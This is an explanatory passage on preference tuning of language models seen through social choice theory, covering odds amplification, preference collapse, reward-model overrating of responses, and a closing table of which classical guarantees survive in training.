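Unanimity gives a simple example. Suppose everyone prefers response a to response b, and the reward model correctly scores a higher by 1. Before tuning, the language model gives a in 1% of cases and b in 50%. Tuning with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a against b by about 2.7, so the model still gives b about 18 times as often as a. Even ideal tuning only multiplies the higher-scoring response's probability by a larger factor, so that response can still end up less probable.

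Strong tuning can have the opposite fault and concentrate nearly all the probability on a few responses. This amplifies majority views and reduces variety, an effect researchers call preference collapse. An extreme case is the model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that named only one colour for Ana, Bob and Carla.

Tuning also favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model scores 1,000 equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. The highest-scoring response will appear about 3.2 units better than it is. Qiu's guarantee does not prevent this, because it covers questions like those in the sample, while tuning leads the model towards responses that the sample may not contain.

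Developers can limit the damage by tuning less aggressively. Nash learning defines its goal in terms of the language model itself, which avoids the gap between a good score and a good model, but it still relies on a learned prediction of what people prefer.

### What survives

| Classical assumption | Training setting | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks a short list | Sparse comparisons from an unlimited range of responses | Guarantees for random samples, and a version of Arrow's theorem |
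| The alternatives are distinct | Many paraphrases of one answer | Stable scores after reweighting, given a suitable measure of similarity |
| Each alternative has its own score | Shared parameters compute every score | Unanimity for weighted sums, with a special rule or evenly spread data |
| The voters are the people affected | Hired annotators judge for others | Guarantees about the annotators, but not about users |
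| The group gets one outcome | The model can adapt to each user | The classical limits, for rules and components that users share |
| The result is final | Tuning optimises the scores further | In ideal tuning, a larger proportional increase for higher-scoring responses |
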